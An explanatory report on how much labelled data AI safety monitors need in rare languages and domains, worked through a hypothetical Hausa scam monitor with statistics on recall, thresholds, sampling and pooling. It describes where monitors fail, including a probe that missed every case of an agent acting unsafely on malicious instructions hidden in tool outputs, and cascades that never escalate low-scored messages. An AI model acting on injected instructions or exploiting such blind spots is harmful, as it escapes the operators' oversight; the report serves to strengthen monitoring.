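# How much labelled data AI safety monitors need for rare languages, domains and tasks

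## What monitors use labels for, and what makes a context rare

A safety monitor scores the requests reaching a deployed AI model, the text the model writes or the actions it takes, so that the operator can block a message, halt an action or pass the case to a person. Developers build and check monitors with oversight labels, which are judgements by people or machines about whether the monitor should flag an input, output or action. Most existing labels cover English text and a few common uses, but people use the same models in hundreds of languages and for many kinds of work.

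Developers add monitors because training alone does not make a model refuse harmful requests reliably enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for adding them to Google's Gemini models. Safety training in English does not carry over reliably to other languages, according to the systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), so refusals are even weaker outside English. Monitors therefore probably have more to catch in the languages for which developers have the fewest labels.

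Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and wants to catch requests for help with scams, such as phishing letters, fake charities, or loan offers made only to collect an advance fee. It builds its monitor on English chats. The company then launches the assistant in Hausa, a West African language with about 77 million speakers, and some months later adds a tool that advises farmers on loans. The Hausa launch changes the language, but the harm stays much the same. The loan tool changes the subject and the task, and it brings in many honest messages about fees, deposits and repayment that closely resemble what the monitor learned to flag.

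### Guard models, activation probes and prompted classifiers

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) to classify text as safe or unsafe. Its training labels have to convey the whole policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of traditional classifiers curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand, and that the classifier infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, without seeing the written version. If the policy changes, the developers must retrain the classifier.

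The choice of examples matters as much as their number. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes splitting a safety policy into fine categories, collecting seed prompts for each and having language models write more. It pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard model does not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Because safety data in other languages is scarce, the material was then machine-translated into 15 more languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a labelled safety dataset for ten African languages, uses the same kind of pairing for scams. In one scenario, about fake fundraising for refugees in the Congolese city of Goma, the unsafe prompt asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency, and the harmless one asks how to register a charity there legally.

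An activation probe is a far smaller classifier that works on the internal activations of the monitored model. As the model reads a message, it computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe averages these lists over the message into one list, x̄, and computes

score = σ(w · x̄ + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill: Kramár and colleagues put the running cost of their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of language models doing the same job. Probes also need few labels. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, speaks of tens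 to hundreds of examples, usually written by a language model.

Monitors can miss far more when the traffic changes. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, the averaging probe missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks and 99% of those buried in very long prompts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) points out that such drops occur even when the monitored model stays the same, and that when the model and the data both change, collecting new labels may cost too much.

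A prompted classifier is a general language model that receives a written policy and a message and decides whether the message breaks the policy. It needs no labelled examples for training. OpenAI recommends its own version, gpt-oss-safeguard, for harms that change quickly and for developers who have too few samples to train a classifier for each risk. The company opening in Hausa can write down what counts as help with a scam and start using a prompted classifier the same day. However, this kind of classifier is slower and needs more computing power, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. The method also relied on earlier human labelling, because OpenAI trained the internal model behind it by rewarding agreement with experts' judgments on other policies.

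In practice the types overlap. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model that takes a text and a yes/no question about a policy, turns the relative strength of the answers "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1, and compares that score with a threshold of 0.5. Operators also chain monitors. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe scored every message and a prompted language model decided only the uncertain 8%. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars were wide.

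The cascade can fail on rare languages because a message that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the prompted language model. If a probe trained on English gives Hausa scam requests low scores, the language model can't correct the mistake, even if it classifies Hausa text well.

### Training, setting the threshold and measuring

Labels have three uses. Training labels fit the monitor's weights. A second set is used to choose the alarm threshold, the score above which the operator acts. A third is used to measure how much harm the finished monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. In this report, "test labels" means the second and third sets.

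*BanglaShield* (2026), a guard model for Bangla, split its 10,245 labelled prompts in the usual proportions: 7,172 for training, 1,024 for validation (the tuning done before the final test) and 2,049 for the test. Developers keep the sets apart because a threshold chosen on the test examples will look better than it is. Kramár and colleagues also used different kinds of ordinary traffic in the two sets, excluding coding requests from validation and using only coding requests in the test. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. Such a weighting reflects a judgement about which errors matter more, and developers can apply it only if they have labelled examples of both attacks and ordinary traffic.

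A prompted classifier removes only the need for training labels. It often returns a plain yes or no instead of a score that needs a threshold, but the choice of model and the wording of the prompt still affect the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Given the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks and missed 9% of short attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 7% and missed 16%. An operator needs labelled cases to choose between the two models, or between two drafts of the policy.

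OpenAI checked gpt-oss-safeguard in the same way, against a "golden set" of trusted labels. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that when the larger model had to apply several policies at once, it classified 46.3% of inputs correctly under all of them. The document also includes a multilingual test of general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, which do not include Hausa. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% correctly in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba, but OpenAI warns that this test does not measure classification under a policy.

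Azime and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a test of several general models as judges of how other models had answered safety prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked or failed to return 5% of its judgements when the unsafe prompts were in English. The share was 36% when they were in African languages, which nobody could have predicted from the English result alone.

### Measuring a monitor on 1,000 messages

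Suppose the company draws 1,000 messages from its English chats and has people label every one. The counts are made up, and real scam requests are probably much rarer.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 20 of 1,000 messages, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the monitor flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three of every four flagged messages are therefore harmless, even with a false positive rate of only 5%.

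Precision depends on prevalence. If the sample contained 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, a monitor with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of 94%. Many test sets are split almost this evenly. *AfriGuard*, for instance, has two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario before quality filtering. Precision measured on such a set does not predict the reviewers' workload after launch.

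Macro F1 combines both kinds of error in one number. The F1 score of a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall for that class, and macro F1 is the plain average over the two classes. In the table the harmful class has an F1 of 0.38 and the harmless class 0.97, so macro F1 is 0.67. The same monitor would have a macro F1 of 0.87 on the evenly split sample. Macro F1 does have one clear advantage over accuracy, which is that a monitor that never flags anything would have an accuracy of about 98% on the messages in the table but a macro F1 of only 0.49. *PL-Guard* (2025) uses macro F1 to compare guard models in Polish. Azime and colleagues report a variant that weights each class by its size, which equals macro F1 on an evenly split test.

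The remaining two measures use the scores without applying a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful message scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. If the harmful message has the higher score in 18,032 of them, AUROC is 0.92. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

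Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall. It is the mean of the precision at each harmful message when messages are ranked from highest score to lowest. If there are only two harmful messages, ranked first and tenth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/10 and the average is 0.6. Unlike AUROC, average precision falls when harm is rare. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, which here is 0.02.

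A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an AI agent that met malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. At a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, one probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. Two other probes had false alarm rates of 19% and 20% at thresholds meant to give 10%. The test had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases the study's own rules required, and it was harsh because each case pooled ten attempts by the agent. In two other settings, monitors with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 caught 64% and 72% of the targets at the 5% threshold. Total failure is therefore not the normal result, but an operator could not have predicted from AUROC alone which result to expect.

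The same gap can occur between languages. Suppose the monitor ranks Hausa messages as well as English ones but gives all the Hausa messages lower scores. Its AUROC within Hausa is still 0.92, but the English threshold misses most of the scams. If the Hausa scores are all higher instead, the threshold flags many honest users. Relabelling the English data cannot reveal either fault. Gao calculates that, to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless examples from the same kind of traffic the monitor will screen.

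### What makes a context rare

A deployment context is a combination of language, subject domain and type of task. General chat in English, general chat in Hausa and farm-loan advice in Hausa are three contexts, even if a single model serves them all. A context is rare if it has little traffic, few labelled examples or few people able to label its messages. When traffic is low, real harmful cases turn up slowly, however many annotators are available. A shortage of labels is the easiest of the three problems to fix with money, provided there are messages to label and people qualified to judge them. A shortage of qualified people can delay a project even when it has both messages and funds.

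These shortages do not always occur together. A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. Hausa, for example, has 77 million speakers, but Azime and colleagues count only about 630 megabytes of Hausa text in a large multilingual web collection. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) scored 8,168 languages on the data, models, benchmarks and reference works that exist for them. The rank correlation between score and number of speakers was 0.456, which they consider too weak to use population as a proxy for the score. Basque and Welsh have few speakers but are supported by well-organised institutions, and they score far higher than their size would suggest. Only 210 of the languages appear in any of the nine benchmarks they counted. Those benchmarks test general ability, so the number of languages with usable safety labels is presumably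 smaller.

Some of the apparent scarcity arises because researchers file one language's data under another's name. Malay, for example, scores low in the index despite some 250 million attributed speakers, largely because its data is filed under Indonesian. A team that needs labels for a language should check the data filed under neighbouring languages before paying for new labels.

Safety research leans even more heavily towards English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and finds that researchers studied English almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. This count of papers is only indirect evidence about labels, but most public labels come from papers.

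English has rare contexts too. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) found that 27% of the papers using the term "low-resource" applied it to tasks and domains with little labelled data. Few English speakers can tell whether a question about a software flaw comes from a defender or an attacker. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label both their attack prompts and the harmless questions that resemble them, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

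The farm-loan tool combines these difficulties. *AfriGuard* has 948 Hausa prompts for training, 20 for validation and 996 for testing, compared with a few hundred items per language in earlier African benchmarks. The 20 validation prompts are far fewer than Gao's minimum for setting a threshold, so the company would have to use some of the test prompts for that. Fraud and scams share one of the dataset's ten harm categories with drug trafficking, smuggling and other crimes, so only a fraction of the prompts cover them. A language model wrote the prompts in English, software translated them and native speakers corrected the translations, so the prompts may not read like the messages that Hausa speakers type. The three Hausa annotators and their coordinator had backgrounds in linguistics and translation. To judge whether a loan offer to a millet farmer is a scam, the company needs someone who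 both reads Hausa and knows rural credit, and fewer people have both skills than have either one.

The amount of labelling needed depends on whether each new context needs its own labels or old labels carry over. Ten languages, ten domains and five types of task make 500 contexts. If labels carry over freely, a developer might label data for each language, domain and task once, which takes 25 labelling efforts. If they do not, the number grows towards 500. The scam monitor's labels would have to carry over from English to Hausa and from open chat to loan advice. Whether they carry over to loan advice depends on what the monitor is meant to detect, as Checkervarty found with probes. The first results for guard models in African languages are discouraging. In tests by Azime and colleagues, nearly half of the models had F1 scores of 53.1% or lower. Some missed harmful prompts and others flagged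 harmless ones. Even if the English training labels carry over to Hausa, the company will need some Hausa test labels to confirm it.

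## How many labels the statistics of rare events demand

In the worked example, the scam monitor caught 16 of 20 harmful messages, a recall of 80%. Because there were only 20 harmful messages, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95% of samples) is wide, running from 58% to 92%. The monitor could be missing anywhere from one scam in twelve to two in five. The example also had a high rate of harm, at 2% of messages. Where harm is rarer, the company may have to label thousands of messages to find 20 scams, and more than a hundred thousand to measure recall well.

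### Finding harmful messages at random

If the prevalence of harmful messages is π, a team that labels randomly chosen messages needs 1/π labels, on average, to find one harmful message. It needs 50 labels at a prevalence of 2%, 625 at 0.16% (the share of Nigerian Twitter posts that researchers found to be hateful) and 1,000 at 0.1%. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) considers tasks in which one item in a million belongs to the class of interest, such as matching records of the same person across large databases.

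The same amount of labelling can therefore yield very different amounts of information. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, all from one day in September 2022, and had three annotators label every tweet. About 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful (some 340 tweets), compared with 0.2% of the Kenyan tweets (about 40). If a monitor caught 80% of the hateful tweets in each sample, the margin of error on its recall would be about 4 percentage points for India and 12 for Kenya, even though each country's sample took 60,000 judgements to label.

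A sample with no harmful messages at all still tells the company something. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random messages contain no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the company labels 1,000 Hausa messages and finds no scams, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. On a service with 100,000 Hausa messages a day, that limit would still allow up to 300 scam requests daily. The rule also gives the number of labels needed to be 95% sure of finding at least one scam, which is about 1,900 at a prevalence of 0.16%. Gao's minimum of 59 harmless examples follows from the same arithmetic, with false alarms in place of scams. A monitor with a false positive rate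 of 5% has slightly less than a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 59 harmless messages.

### The cost of measuring recall

Only harmful messages count towards recall. For a true recall R and a 95% margin of error of w either way, the number of harmful messages needed is

h = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / w².

To estimate a recall of R = 0.8 with a 95% confidence interval of ±w = 0.05, the team needs h = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 positive examples. In a random sample, a fraction π of the examples are positive on average, where π is the prevalence, so the team needs about h/π labels in all. At a prevalence of 0.16%, that is about 154,000 labels.

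| Prevalence | Random labels for recall ±10 points | Random labels for recall ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 620 | 2,460 |
| 2% | 3,100 | 12,300 |
| 0.16% | 39,000 | 154,000 |
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 246,000 |
| 0.01% | 620,000 | 2,460,000 |

Marchant and Rubinstein derive the same dependence on prevalence and contrast it with accuracy, the share of all messages that the monitor classifies correctly. The number of labels needed to measure accuracy does not depend directly on prevalence, because every labelled message counts. But accuracy is a poor measure of how well a monitor catches rare harm. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) examined this problem in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the word. They built a crude filter from ten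 keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. By the formula above, a platform would need about 5,800 random labels to measure that recall to within 5 points, but only about 73 to measure the more flattering accuracy figure equally precisely.

Almost all the labels are needed for messages the monitor did not flag. Suppose the company labelled every flagged message and so knew exactly how many scams the monitor had caught. At a prevalence of 0.16% and a recall of 80%, it would still have to label about 123,000 unflagged messages to get the same margin of 5 points, because only about one in 3,100 of them is a missed scam. Wei and colleagues give similar figures for rare events in general. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes 95,941 random labels,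 and to within a tenth takes 383,762.

If the team labels too few unflagged messages, its estimate of the monitor's recall will often be too high. Lawyers face the same difficulty when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the example of a search that returns 1,000 relevant documents but misses another 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it doesn't return, so its true recall is 25%. A reviewer who checks 100 of the unreturned documents counts each relevant one as 1,000. Finding three gives a recall of about 25%, finding one gives about 50%, and finding none, which happens in about one sample in twenty, gives 100%. The average estimate is 31%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system have an incentive to keep the sample small, so that they are less likely to find a miss.

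Larger samples can leave wide intervals too. In a 2009 research exercise on legal search, one team's estimated recall was 78%, and Webber recalculates the 95% interval as 45% to 93%. The usual formula, which assumes that errors are symmetrical, gave an upper limit of 107%. He recommends modelling the number of relevant documents in each part of the collection separately, then simulating the resulting recall.

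The company could instead write 246 scam requests in Hausa and count how many the monitor catches. This is far cheaper, and datasets of written prompts such as *AfriGuard* make it possible. However, it measures recall only on scams that the writers thought of, in the writers' own phrasing. Tonneau and colleagues compared hate-speech detectors on several kinds of test and found a mean average precision of 87% on purpose-written cases, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9% on their random tweets. Part of that fall reflects the rarity of hate in the random tweets, so we can't tell from these figures how far recall itself fell. But the best detector for each language or country never reached 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold. Written tests are useful for finding types of scam that the monitor cannot recognise. A monitor that fails them needs no expensive field test, but passing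 them is weaker evidence of how well a monitor works.

### Precision and the alarm threshold

Precision depends on three quantities: recall r, the false positive rate f and the prevalence π. A share rπ of all traffic is harmful and flagged, and a share f(1 − π) is harmless and flagged, so

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will raise mostly false alarms if only 0.1% of messages are harmful. Out of 100,000 messages, it will flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 90/1,089, or about 8%. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

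Measuring precision takes comparatively few labels, because the team labels only a random sample of flagged messages. About 116 labels are enough to estimate a precision of 8% to within 5 percentage points, and about 730 to estimate it to within 2. In the example, reviewers also find a scam in about one of every 12 flagged messages, compared with one of every 1,000 random messages.

An operator can set the threshold without any labels. The monitor flags a share rπ + f(1 − π) of all traffic, which is 1.09% in the example. This is close to the false positive rate of 1% because nearly all the traffic is harmless. An operator who wants a false positive rate of about 1% can therefore collect the scores of recent unlabelled messages and put the threshold where 1% of them lie above it. This helps with a new language. If Hausa messages score lower than English ones, the company will notice a low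 flag rate on the first day, without any Hausa labels. It can then choose a separate threshold for Hausa, although it still won't know how many scams that threshold catches.

The flag rate stops approximating the false positive rate once true alarms make up a large part of all alarms. If the company wants a false positive rate of 0.1% and the prevalence is also 0.1%, a monitor with 90% recall that meets the target flags 0.19% of traffic. An operator who mistakes that figure for the false positive rate will raise the threshold and miss more scams. In the earlier table of 1,000 messages, with a prevalence of 2%, the monitor flagged 6.5% of traffic at a false positive rate of 5%. The flag rate is still an upper bound on the false positive rate as long as the monitor flags harmful messages more often than harmless ones.

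The unlabelled messages must also resemble the traffic that the monitor will screen. A sample of messages that users have reported, or of messages from a week with a large scam campaign, contains too many harmful ones. A threshold based on Hausa chats from before the loan tool's launch could flag many honest farmers.

### Sampling by monitor score

Most of the labels needed to measure recall go to unflagged messages, so the team can reduce the total by labelling more heavily where misses are most likely. It divides the traffic into bands by monitor score, labels a larger share of the higher bands, and weights each label by one divided by the message's chance of selection. This is stratified sampling with inverse-probability weights. If the team labels one message in 100 from a band, each scam it finds there counts as 100.

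Suppose the Hausa service has handled 10 million messages, including 16,000 scam requests, and the monitor has caught 80% of those requests. The company doesn't know the values in the third column.

| Score band | Messages | Scams | Messages labelled | Weight of each label | Scams expected among the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 100 | 128 |
| Just below the threshold | 400,000 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 100 | 24 |
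| Low | 9,500,000 | 800 | 2,500 | 3,800 | 0.2 |

The company uses 7,500 labels, about a twentieth of what random sampling would require. Four times out of five, the 2,500 labels in the low band will include no scams. If the other bands come out as expected, the company then estimates a recall of 12,800/15,200, or 84%. A single scam in the low band would count as 3,800 and lower the estimate to 67%. Even if the team finds none, the rate in the low band could be as high as 3/2,500 by the rule of three, which would mean 11,400 missed scams there and a recall of 48%.

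More labels in the low band would fix this, but they would use up much of the saving in labels. The best allocation gives each band labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, adjusted for how strongly the band affects recall. In this example the company would need about 61,000 labels to get within 5 points, including about 42,000 in the low band. That total is 60% lower than with random sampling.

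Savings on real data have been smaller. On the news comments, Wei and colleagues cut the number of labels by up to half by sampling according to a fine-tuned language model's scores. They then estimated the share of personal attacks among visible comments in six Reddit forums to within a fifth of its value, and dividing the comments into score bands reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. In a legal advice forum, for instance, the number fell from 7,591 to 5,027. The scoring model was trained on a different forum, so the method tolerated some change of context. Using more bands did not help at very low prevalence, because the team had too few trial labels in each band to work out how to divide the remaining labels among the bands.

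A poor scoring model cannot bias the result, because people make the final judgement and the weights correct for the uneven sampling, but it does make the method less efficient. If the monitor cannot tell Hausa scams from other Hausa messages, the scams it misses are scattered through the low band, and the method does little better than random sampling. It therefore probably saves the fewest labels in the languages where the monitor is weakest.

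Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used score-based sampling every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which selects images in proportion to their views and risk score, with a small minimum so that every image has some chance of selection. The team tracks the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the weight of each label. If 90 of 100 labels have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 14. When a day's prevalence estimate jumps, the system relabels the same images and sends the violations that most influence the estimate to experts.

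Marchant and Rubinstein's method recalculates which items to label after each batch. It performed better than, or competitively with, four simpler methods in six of seven tests. Such methods choose messages for testing a finished monitor, unlike active learning, which chooses messages for training one. Labels selected for training can also be used for testing only if the team records each message's chance of selection and that chance was never zero.

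### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Another way to reduce human labelling is to have a language model label a large sample. Pinterest does this for its daily figures, after checking the model against the majority vote of three human labels. But the model's mistakes distort the estimate more when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false detections as true ones, so harm appears nearly twice as common as it is.

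If the company knows the labeller's recall r and false positive rate f, it can correct the measured prevalence with the Rogan–Gladen formula from epidemiology:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

With r = 90%, f = 0.1% and a measured prevalence of 0.19%, the corrected figure is 0.1%. If the company wrongly believes that f is 0.15%, the corrected figure falls to 0.04%. Small errors in f therefore matter, and estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 labels, as shown above. *Counting the Uncounted (2026)*, which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, avoids the problem by applying the correction only to reports that a keyword search had already selected, where human checking put the prevalence at 78%.

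Prediction-powered inference corrects the machine labels without separate estimates of r and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to get valid confidence intervals whatever model makes the predictions. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(average machine label on many messages) + (average of human label minus machine label on a few).

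Suppose the model marks 3.0% of 100,000 messages as harmful. People label another 1,000 messages, chosen at random, and find 20 harmful ones, while the model marks 32 of the same 1,000. The model overcounts by 1.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 1.8%. This estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased, provided the human sample comes from the same traffic.

How many human labels this saves depends on how closely the human and machine labels agree. The variance of the estimate has two parts. Labelling more messages by machine shrinks one, but only more human labels shrink the other, which comes from disagreements between people and the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) expresses both parts in terms of the model's error rates. Under the paper's formula, with a prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90%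 and a false positive rate of 1%, the simple version needs about ten times as many human labels as the company would need without the model, because the 1% of false alarms adds far more noise than the rare harm itself.

*PPI++ (2023)* addresses this danger with a tuning parameter, λ, which sets how much the machine labels count. The estimate becomes

(average human label) + λ × (average machine label on many messages − average machine label on the human-labelled ones).

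At λ = 0 the estimate uses only human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the simple version. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation? (2026)* notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ and that a well-chosen λ never does worse than human labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.08 and saves only 7% of the human labels. If the model's false positive rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, the saving would be about 81%. When harm is rare and machine labels are plentiful, the formula of Chen and colleagues implies that the share of human labels saved is roughly the model's recall times its precision. A model with 90% recall and 8% precision saves about 7%, and one with 90% on both saves about 81%.

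These figures are for measuring prevalence. Measuring a monitor's recall requires the model to find scams among the messages the monitor let through, where only one in 3,100 is harmful. A model that found half of them with a false positive rate of 0.01% would save about 31% of the human labels. It would save less if it misread the same Hausa expressions as the monitor. Choosing λ is also difficult when 1,000 human labels include only one or two harmful messages.

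Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved more generally, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, that no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judging model is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In their experiments with exam questions and chat answers, larger reductions occurred only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones. A company that uses a large language model to check a small probe may well have a much stronger judge in English. It can't assume the same in Hausa, because many of Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgements on *AfriGuard*'s African-language prompts were missing.

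A judge that agrees with people on most items can still give a biased estimate of prevalence. Dorner and colleagues show that the bias can be as large as the share of items on which the judge and people disagree. With 99% agreement, the bias could be one percentage point, which is ten times a prevalence of 0.1%.

### Pooling results across contexts

The methods described so far reduce the labels needed in one context. A company with ten languages can also use each language's result to inform the others. Looking at ten small samples separately can lead to false conclusions, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) show by simulation in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They gave ten languages the same true error rate of 10% and tested each on 100 cases. The highest and lowest measured error rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, by chance. With 400 cases each, the gap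 was 4.6 points.

Partial pooling reduces this noise by moving each language's result towards the average of all of them. The estimate is

k × (the language's own result) + (1 − k) × (the average), with k = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where s² is the variance due to the small sample and τ² is the variance of true performance between languages. Suppose that average recall is 80% and that the monitor catches 12 of 20 Hausa scams, or 60%. The sampling variance is about 0.8 × 0.2/20 = 0.008. If true recall varies between languages with a standard deviation of 5 points, k is 0.24 and the pooled estimate for Hausa is 75%. If the standard deviation is 15 points, k is 0.74 and the estimate is 65%.

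The same formula shows how many labels pooling replaces. With a spread of 5 points, the results from other languages are as informative as 64 additional harmful messages in Hausa. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the company would have to label 40,000 random messages to find that many. With a spread of 15 points, the results are only as informative as about seven harmful messages, which would take some 4,400 labels to find. Pooling therefore replaces more labels when languages are more alike. To estimate the spread, the company needs decent samples from several languages, and it is most likely to have them for well-served languages.

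It is sometimes reasonable to treat performance as nearly constant. *Counting the Uncounted* combines several years of data to estimate the recall of its keyword search, on the reasoning that recall depends on how police officers write, not on the year. That assumption is less safe across languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well guard models ranked implicit hate speech above harmless text that resembled it. Two larger models had an average AUROC of 0.81 over nine languages, but scored only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin script, barely better than guessing. The models were built to judge requests to AI systems, not to detect hate speech. Even so, pooling the languages would have pulled the Arabic and Hindi estimates towards the much higher average and hidden the failures that most needed attention.

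An operator who wants to detect such failures needs separate test labels. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, if the normal error rate is 10%, an operator needs about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 if the difference is 5 points. The operator needs that many cases for each combination it wants to compare, such as one type of error on one type of harm in one language. Measuring missed scams requires messages that are scams. If these make up 0.16% of live traffic, a team sampling from that traffic would have to label about 125,000 messages per language to detect the 10-point difference and 500,000 to detect the 5-point difference.

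One large sample can cover many contexts, as Pinterest's does for countries and parts of its site, but it will contain few examples from a rare context. If 1% of a random sample of 10,000 messages is in Hausa, that is only 100 messages, and the chance that at least one of them is a scam is about 15%.

Using most labels for training suits datasets in which harmful examples are plentiful, but in live traffic, testing may need most of the labels. An activation probe may need only hundreds of training examples, while measuring its recall to within 5 points at a prevalence of 0.16% takes 154,000 random labels, or about 61,000 in the favourable example of sampling by score. The training examples may also serve several languages if what the probe learns carries over. Test labels can be shared across languages only if the company needs just the average recall. A single random sample of 154,000 messages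 would measure that average over all ten languages if the prevalence in the combined traffic were 0.16%. Measuring recall equally well in each language by random sampling would take 1.54 million labels, and the loan tool would need a further set of its own.

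## Experiments that label a small sample in a new language

The most direct way to adapt the company's English scam monitor to Hausa is to label a small sample of Hausa messages and continue training the monitor on them. Researchers call this few-shot transfer. In zero-shot transfer, developers use the English-trained classifier in the new language without any new training labels. Most experiments on the two methods deal with hate speech, news topics or grammar instead of scams, but they measure how fast a classifier improves as people label more examples.

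### Hate speech in five languages

Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) made an early systematic measurement in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*. They fine-tuned XLM-T, a multilingual language model adapted to Twitter posts, to recognise hate speech in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian. For each language they drew random samples of 12 sizes, from 10 to 2,000 tweets. They drew ten samples of each size because a single small sample can be unrepresentative by chance. They first trained some of the models on 20,000 English examples. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a single-language model for each language.

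The table gives the average macro F1 of XLM-T on held-out tweets from the same dataset. The English examples here are ones annotators wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers.

| | No English, 20 labels | 200 | 2,000 | English first, 20 labels | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
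| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Italian | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Averaged over the five languages, going from 20 labels to 200 brings about three quarters of the total improvement without English training and about two thirds with it. The next 1,800 labels bring the rest. The exception is Hindi without English training, where the model had learned almost nothing from 200 labels. It scored about the same as a model that never flagged anything, which would get 0.47 because only 12.3% of the Hindi tweets were hateful.

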